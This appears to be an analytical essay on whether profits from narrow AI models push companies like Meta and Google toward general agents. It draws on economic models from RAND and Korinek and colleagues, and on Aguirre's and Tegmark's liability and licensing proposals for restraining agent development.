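Google DeepMind also made AlphaFold, a narrow model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories might otherwise spend months or years working out a protein's shape. AlphaFold solved much of this problem in 2020. Its free database has predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the model's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

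Because the database is free, nearly all of this value went to other people. Alphabet is trying to earn money from the work through Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company it set up in 2021. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects succeed. Alphabet takes in $82.5 million in less than two hours and $2.9 billion in less than three days. Isomorphic raised another $600 million in 2025, but from investors rather than customers.

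AlphaFold therefore didn't earn nearly enough to redirect Google's strategy. Narrow scientific models could still become very profitable, since new drugs take many years to develop and Isomorphic is young. But even a drug that brought in $10 billion a year, which would make it one of the world's best-selling, would add only 2.5% to Alphabet's 2025 revenue. A narrow model would have to produce several such drugs before it could compete with Search for the attention of Alphabet's leaders.

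AlphaFold's success led to one new company, while a rival's chatbot led Google to reorganize its AI research within five months, even though the chatbot was earning very little at the time. Google seems to have responded much more strongly to a threat to its main business than to a scientific success in a new one.

### Narrow profits as funding

Advertising pays for most of Meta's general AI research. In the first half of 2026, Meta's operations produced $64.1 billion in cash, and its capital spending was $50.9 billion. Meta could cover all of that spending from its own business, while Anthropic has needed outside investors and long-term computing contracts to work on that scale.

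Meta could also have returned the money to shareholders, as it did in the first half of 2025, when it spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares. It bought back none in the first half of 2026, and it borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. Lenders presumably expected the advertising business to repay them, because Muse had not yet been released. Narrow profits thus pay for some general research directly and make it cheap to borrow for the rest.

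On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta had received many offers to rent its computing capacity for well above what it had paid. He thought it would be foolish to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because AI products built on the same machines should earn more. Meta may still rent some out, but a company that needed the cash would have found those offers much harder to refuse.

However, profits only made general research affordable for Meta and Google. The companies could equally have paid larger dividends, so something else must explain why they chose to fund the research.

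### Agents as a threat to advertising

A personal agent could damage the advertising business that pays for it, because someone who asks an agent to buy running shoes may never see a shoe shop's ad. Wallace (2026) raises this possibility for Meta in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*. The danger to Google may be greater, since retail experts in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) call shopping agents a "natural evolution from search".

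The replacement effect would discourage Meta from building such an agent if no other company could build one. Suppose Meta earns $3 from ads that lead to the sale of a pair of shoes, but would earn only a $1 fee if its own agent arranged the sale. Without rivals, the agent would cost Meta $2 per sale. If a rival's agent will take the sale anyway, Meta loses the $3 regardless, and its own agent would recover $1. Meta plans to earn money from Muse through transaction fees and subscriptions, according to *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S, 2026).

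This gives a company with a large narrow business a reason to build general agents: to protect its existing revenue. At its second-quarter pace, Meta's advertising revenue was about $237 billion a year, so losing a tenth of it would cost the company nearly $24 billion a year. A small company with no advertising revenue doesn't have this reason.

Zuckerberg expects somebody to build these agents. He called a widely used personal agent "almost inevitable" and thought it extremely likely that billions of people would have one in five years. Meta already depends on rivals to reach most of its users, whose phones run Apple's or Google's software. When Apple let iPhone users block apps from tracking them in 2021, Meta estimated that it lost about $10 billion in the following year. If people start shopping and messaging through an agent, the agent's owner could have similar power over Meta.

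Agents have not yet visibly hurt sales. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew 26%, and Google's Search revenue grew about 13% in 2025. Agents may be less dangerous to advertising than they seem, they may be too new to have done much harm, or Google may have protected Search by adding Gemini to it. None of these explanations can be ruled out yet. Meta's executives presented agents to investors mostly as a new source of revenue. Fear for the advertising business is a plausible motive at Meta, but it is better documented at Google, where the change of strategy closely followed a rival's launch.

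### What the leaders want

Both companies' leaders have wanted general AI for a long time. In 2000, Google co-founder Larry Page described artificial intelligence as the ultimate version of Google. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, which was openly trying to build general AI. This was eight years before ChatGPT, and no chatbot threatened Search, so fear of one can't explain the purchase.

At Meta, Zuckerberg committed the money before he knew whether the models would work. In the interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend "like, $100 billion, $200 billion" and asking Wang if he was sure. He also gave a very broad reason for spending so much, saying that superintelligence would help Meta run itself better and build "all kinds of different things". He holds a majority of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't have stopped him. Explaining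 the spending in October 2025, he said Meta should build capacity early in case superintelligence arrived as soon as the optimists expected (AllMind AI, *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call*, 2025).

Zuckerberg's record also suggests that he can tolerate losses for years. Reality Labs lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $431 million. Advertising has paid for that project too, but the project hasn't become a profitable business.

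Meta's leaders still care whether general AI brings a return. Li took Wang aside several times at the end of 2025 to warn him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta is also moving money from virtual reality to AI, which suggests that poor results eventually matter. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that, on the October 2026 call, Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse's use of computing power ten times more efficient within a year and expected high profits within several years. The leaders seem willing to invest well before there is evidence of a return, and profits from narrow models let them wait for it.

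All three explanations apply to Meta. Advertising supplied the money, and both ambition and fear of rivals gave Zuckerberg reasons to spend it on general AI. His public statements don't reveal which reason mattered more, because a chief executive who wanted to build superintelligence out of ambition would still have good reason to tell investors that it will be profitable.

### Companies that kept to narrow models

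Unlike Meta and Google, Netflix profits from narrow models but hasn't tried to build a general-purpose model to compete with Gemini or Muse. Its recommendation models choose which films and series each subscriber sees first. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. They valued personalization and recommendations at more than $1 billion a year, mainly because satisfied subscribers are less likely to cancel.

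The most likely explanation is that Netflix sells the shows themselves. An agent might choose a film better than Netflix does, but the viewer would still need a subscription to watch it. A general agent therefore threatens Netflix much less than it does a company that earns money when people look at ads. Making more shows is also an obvious use for Netflix's money, and its leaders never set out to build general AI.

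Airbnb is in a similar position, though agents overlap more with its business. It uses narrow models to rank homes, and an agent that plans whole trips could come between Airbnb and its guests. *Why Muse May Never Need Ads* (MBI Deep Dives, 2026) reports that Airbnb introduced AI search soon after Muse launched, and that the delivery company DoorDash released an agent that takes orders by text message. Both companies responded to a general agent with tools for their own kind of work. They can do this because an agent that books a room or orders dinner still needs someone to supply the homes or couriers. Amazon went further and blocked Muse from its store, but it also develops general-purpose models, so it isn't a counter-example.

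These companies show that profits from narrow models don't automatically lead to general research. But they are only weak evidence that such profits reduce the overall pressure to build general AI, because a company that doesn't build a general model can still use another company's. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of general-purpose models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb therefore adds to the demand for general models even though it isn't developing one.

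### Why a few companies can't settle the question

Meta and Google both earn most of their money from advertising, have enormous data centers, and have founders who control a majority of the votes. Any of these could explain why they are pursuing general agents, so their example doesn't establish that success with narrow models increases the pressure to build them. A bank that earns just as much from fraud detection might behave like Netflix. A list of companies chosen because they are famous for AI will also leave out most of the ones that never tried to build general agents.

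Researchers who are good at training very large ranking models can often train language models too. Meta may have succeeded at advertising and become interested in general AI for the same reasons, in which case its advertising success didn't cause its interest in general AI.

Meta's spending shows that large profits from narrow models don't always stop a company from pursuing general AI, but we can't tell whether those profits made Zuckerberg less eager to pursue it, because nobody can observe Meta without them. Without its advertising profits, Meta might have wanted general agents even more, having no good business to fall back on, but it would have had far less money to build them. To measure the effect on eagerness, a researcher would need many companies with similar wealth, skills and leadership but different profits from narrow models, and only a handful of companies can afford to build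 a frontier model.

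## Estimates of what a world limited to AI tools would give up

With so few companies to compare, economists can instead model two whole economies, one with autonomous AI and one without. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Sytsma treats these as extremes that bound the possible outcomes and doesn't predict that either will happen.

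### How the RAND model works

Both economies produce output from capital and labor. In Tool World,

*Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − *α*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. Sytsma sets *α* at 0.35, so doubling the workforce alone raises output by 57%, since 2^0.65 is about 1.57. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

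*Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × (*L* + *ω* × *N*))^(1 − *α*).

Here *N* is the number of agents, and *ω*, which ranges from 1 to 10, is the number of human workers each agent can replace. The formula treats people and agents as perfect substitutes, so a shortage of people never holds the economy back.

Firms get more agents by buying computing hardware:

*N* = *χ* × *C*,

where *C* is the stock of hardware and *χ* is the number of agents that each unit can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware, and the price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. From a date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help to create more agents. Sytsma represents this by letting *χ* rise as hardware gets cheaper.

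Technology improves through research:

growth rate of *A* = *λ* × *R* / *A*^*φ*,

where *R* is research effort, *λ* is the productivity of research, and *φ* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. (Sytsma's printed equation places *φ* differently, but this version matches his explanation, and discoveries get harder in both.) In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, and each is worth between 1 and 20 people.

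Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing a different combination of values from these ranges each time.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large. In 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because Agent World has few agents and they aren't very productive.

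### What drives the gap

The number of agents that a unit of hardware can run, *χ*, explains more of the difference between runs than anything else. Sytsma calls the range for *χ* highly speculative, and its highest value is a thousand times its lowest.

Suppose a simplified economy has 100 million workers and 2 billion units of computing hardware, and each agent does the work of five people. Capital and technology stay fixed.

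| Agents per unit of hardware | Number of agents | Equivalent human workers | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 million | 100 million | 57% |
| 0.001 | 2 million | 10 million | 6.4% |
| 0.00001 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.065% |

The same hardware could therefore transform the economy or make almost no difference, depending on a number that nobody knows.

Sytsma doesn't report wages, but his production formula implies them if workers earn what they add to output. In the first row of the table, output rises by 57% while the effective workforce doubles, so the wage for the same work falls by 22%. If capital also doubled, output would double too, and wages would return to their original level. Better technology could then raise them above that level.

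The gap between the two worlds also depends on the limits of Tool World's tools, which raise output only by speeding up research. A program that helps a lawyer review contracts faster adds nothing directly to output, which helps explain why AI tools raise annual growth by only 0.2 percentage points. Tool World also excludes AI that replaces workers, such as robotaxis.

Sytsma's gap therefore includes much of the value that good narrow models would supply, so it probably overstates what general agents would add beyond them within his model.

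### An estimate that includes wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates wages in three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. One input it varies is the share of AI use that automates a task instead of helping a person do it. Cognitive jobs in the table are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

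| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use that automates (input) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
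| Income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These differences don't isolate the effect of autonomy, because AI is also more capable, more widely used and more productive in the more extreme scenarios. But they show how an economy could gain a lot from automation while its workers gain little. In the extreme scenario, output rises by about a third and labor's share of it falls by about a quarter, so total labor income is only 0.5% higher than without AI. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, which could give investors a strong reason to pay for automation.

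Korinek and colleagues disagree with Sytsma about how much the economy would gain from faster research. In Sytsma's runs, economies where agents make up at least 90% of researchers grow more than 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045, while those where agents make up less than a quarter gain little. In Korinek and colleagues' 2026 model, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because physical tasks, such as running laboratory experiments, still slow research down.

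The two models also cover different periods. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 and leave out some ways research and automation could reinforce each other, so they regard their research effect as a likely lower bound. Sytsma's largest gains come later, after agents have replaced nearly all human researchers. Those gains are believable only if agents can also do the physical work of research or make it much less important.

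### Agents that search and negotiate

Growth models do little to explain why a particular customer would want an agent. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point to transaction costs, the time and trouble of using a market. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine which work firms do themselves and which they buy. Transaction costs include finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises. An AI agent could do much of this for a user very cheaply.

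Suppose a family is moving house and movers' prices are spread evenly between $1,000 and $1,400. The lowest of *n* quotes will average 1,000 + 400/(*n* + 1) dollars. If getting each quote takes $25 worth of the family's time, it should stop at three, because a fourth would lower the expected price by only $20. If an AI agent can get quotes for $1 each, it should collect 19.

| | Quotes | Expected price | Cost of searching | Total |
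|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 3 | $1,100 | $75 | $1,175 |
| Agent | 19 | $1,020 | $19 | $1,039 |

The agent saves the family $136. With a narrow model that predicts the price of a move, the family could recognize $1,020 as a good offer, but somebody would still have to find a mover willing to accept it, agree on a date, and complain if the truck didn't arrive.

Narrow prediction models also accept only certain kinds of input. Shahidi and colleagues note that Netflix's recommendation system can't recommend financial products, even if people's viewing habits contain clues about which ones would suit them. An agent that understands ordinary language can take almost any request and ask questions when the request is unclear. This flexibility matters most when preferences are complicated. A home buyer, for example, may care about schools, noise, light, commuting time and dozens of other things,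 while a seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale.

Specialized agents can also search and negotiate. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "horizontal" agents, which work across many markets, from "vertical" ones, which specialize in a field such as travel or taxes. A vertical agent may do its job better because it has the right tools and safeguards. A horizontal agent can remember a user's preferences and apply them in other markets, so someone who has explained a bad back when booking a flight doesn't have to explain it again when buying a mattress. Once good specialized agents are available, a general agent adds value only through advantages of this kind.

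The developer may not earn much of the value either. Software is cheap to copy, so competition could push the price of agents down, and companies might give them away with advertising or bundle them with phones. Prices could stay higher if agents with more computing power get better deals, because people would pay more for help with buying a house than a toaster. Shahidi and colleagues explain where demand might come from, but they don't estimate its size or put figures on these price effects.

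### Aguirre's rules for autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposes rules to weaken companies' incentives to build general agents. His chapter *How to not build AGI*, in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable chatbot that can't act on its own is general but passive. Aguirre would regulate systems like these too, but would apply his strictest rules only to those with all three properties.

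Aguirre would start with limits on computation. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in training or run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, though regulators could adjust both figures. Only a few companies make the advanced chips that the largest models need, and those chips can contain hardware that reports or restricts their use. He admits that the limits would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and might have to fall as algorithms improve.

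For systems below the limits, Aguirre would use legal liability. In the United States, someone harmed by a product or service often has to prove that the company was at fault. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems with all three properties, so the developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of the responsible companies. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could be criminal.

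A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, below a lower computation threshold or reliably controllable. This gives companies a financial reason to make their systems weak, narrow or passive.

Licensing would add to this. The tiers proposed in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* rely on safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

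| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set limits, and a permanent off switch |
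| Above either computation limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A customer can connect a chatbot to a browser and a payment card, so the definition of "passive" matters. To count as passive under Aguirre's proposal, a model must remain largely unable to act alone even after modest modification. He acknowledges that it may be hard to make a very general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. For many companies, building a narrow model might therefore be the more dependable way to qualify for lower liability.

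### Tegmark's case for tool AI

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the same institute, would make developers prove that their systems are safe. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which companies can't sell until they meet safety standards. He wants the same for AI, with light rules for tools that can do little harm and numerical safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems. Since nobody knows how to control AGI, developers couldn't release it under these rules, but the prospect of selling it would give them a strong incentive to solve the problem.

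Tegmark uses "tool AI" to mean any AI that stays under human control and is useful for a particular purpose. His definition is much broader than Karnofsky's, which covers only AI that gives advice. Tegmark's examples include self-driving cars, and a general agent would also qualify if its developer could prove that people could control it. One commenter objected that this makes "tool AI" little more than a new name for safe AI. That seems right, and it makes his proposal harder to test because nobody can say in advance which products would qualify.

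### Whether tools could supply most of the benefits

Tegmark and Aguirre both claim that people can get most of what they want from AI without AGI. Tegmark writes that AGI currently adds little beyond what tools will be able to deliver. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that doctors and scientists need powerful tools more than machines that replace them. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

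On average, Sytsma's Tool World is 3% richer in 2045 than an economy without AI, and his Agent World is 268% richer. By that measure, tools supply about 1% of the possible gain. Aguirre and Tegmark's tools can do far more than Sytsma's, so this figure is weaker evidence against their position than it appears. Both men would allow robotaxis, for instance, and tools that make ordinary workers more productive.

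Aguirre's rules might permit some of the agents in Agent World. His exemption for weak systems covers AI below the level of a human expert, and the least productive agents in Sytsma's model are only as productive as an average worker. An office could perhaps use thousands of them under ordinary liability. The rules would then reduce output by less than the RAND comparison suggests, but they would also leave plenty of demand for general agents.

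The RAND results are compatible with the claim that tools could supply most of the benefits, but they show that it depends on how much growth requires agents that replace expert researchers. If nearly all of it does, a rule against such agents would give up a great deal of growth. If laboratories and other physical work hold research back, as in the 2026 model, the rule would give up much less. Tegmark and Aguirre offer examples of useful tools but no estimate that could settle the question.

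Aguirre also argues that stopping short of AGI would protect wages. He cites earlier work by Korinek and others in which wages rise as AI automates parts of jobs, then collapse once it can replace whole workers. The 2026 scenarios only partly fit this pattern. In the extreme one, cognitive workers' wages fall 11.5%, but the average wage still rises because AI doesn't take over physical work before 2030.

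Even if tools could provide nearly everything people want, companies might still earn more from agents, so a claim about benefits to humanity doesn't show that commercial pressure to build agents would be weak. AlphaFold, for example, has been enormously useful to biologists but has earned Alphabet very little.

### Why voluntary restraint is unstable

Sytsma estimates that getting agents that can copy themselves one month sooner is worth about 5% of annual output, or roughly $1.4 trillion for the United States. A company that captured 1% of that would gain $14 billion for each month it saved. The estimate is very uncertain, but a company that believed anything like it would find it hard to wait while its rivals continued.

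Customers face a similar problem. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job seekers who use AI to send many more applications. Each applicant improves their own chances, but employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. An applicant who stopped using AI would fall behind. Demand for agents can therefore grow even where everyone would be better off with fewer of them. Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools thus applies to customers as well as developers.

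Aguirre concludes that governments must restrain companies and that international agreements must restrain governments. Tegmark is more optimistic about governments and thinks the United States and China would each ban uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, because whichever country built it would lose control of it. Commenters on his essay replied that a government might still take the risk if it feared a rival's AGI more than its own. His argument works only if leaders in both countries are convinced that AGI would be uncontrollable.

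### Comparing the gain with the harm

A large economic gain from agents wouldn't by itself justify building them. Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved AI safety, then calculates how much Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth to offset its lower output through 2045. He estimates 1.2 to 2.8 times annual output, with the lower figure for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

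Fairly small risks could outweigh the gain. For the planner least averse to risk, Agent World is worth as much as a 23% increase in Tool World's output. That planner's utility rises with the square root of output, so a 10% chance of losing everything would cancel the advantage, since 0.9 × √1.23 is about 1. If the planner is slightly more averse to risk, a total loss is infinitely bad under Sytsma's utility formula, so any chance of it would rule out Agent World. That conclusion is too extreme to guide policy, but the 10% figure leaves out the value of the lives lost in such a disaster.

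A company keeps much of the profit from an agent, while other people would suffer most of the harm if the agent caused a disaster. The company could therefore want to build a system that a careful government would reject.

### How liability could make narrow models the better business

Liability is meant to close this gap between private profit and public harm. Suppose a company can earn $10 billion a year from a general agent or $6 billion from a set of harmless narrow models. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion a year.

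- If victims have to prove fault and would succeed only one time in ten, the company expects to pay $1 billion a year. It still makes $9 billion from the agent and builds it.
- If strict liability makes the company pay for all the damage, its expected profit from the agent falls to zero and it sells the narrow models.
- If the company has only $300 billion to pay with, its expected payment is $3 billion. The agent then earns $7 billion, which is again more than the narrow models earn.

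Liability is weakest against the largest disasters because no company can pay for them. Aguirre partly addresses this by proposing to make executives personally liable and let judges stop dangerous projects. He also says that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and that licensing has to take over. Regulators can refuse a license before a system does any harm, however much money the developer has, but they have to recognize the danger in time.

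Governments could also use milder measures to make automation less profitable. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, suggests using existing institutions such as taxes, professional standards and labor organizations. A rule that a licensed accountant must check every audit, for example, would raise the cost of an autonomous accounting agent without banning it.

In the liability example, better narrow models would make the rules more effective. If the company could pay only $300 billion after a disaster, the agent would earn $7 billion, so the company would prefer the narrow models if they earned $8 billion instead of $6 billion. For the rules to work, the expected penalty has to exceed the difference between what the agent and the narrow models would earn. Profitable narrow models reduce that difference as long as they don't raise the agent's earnings too. They also give companies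 something to sell while they wait for a license, which might make them less determined to fight the rules.
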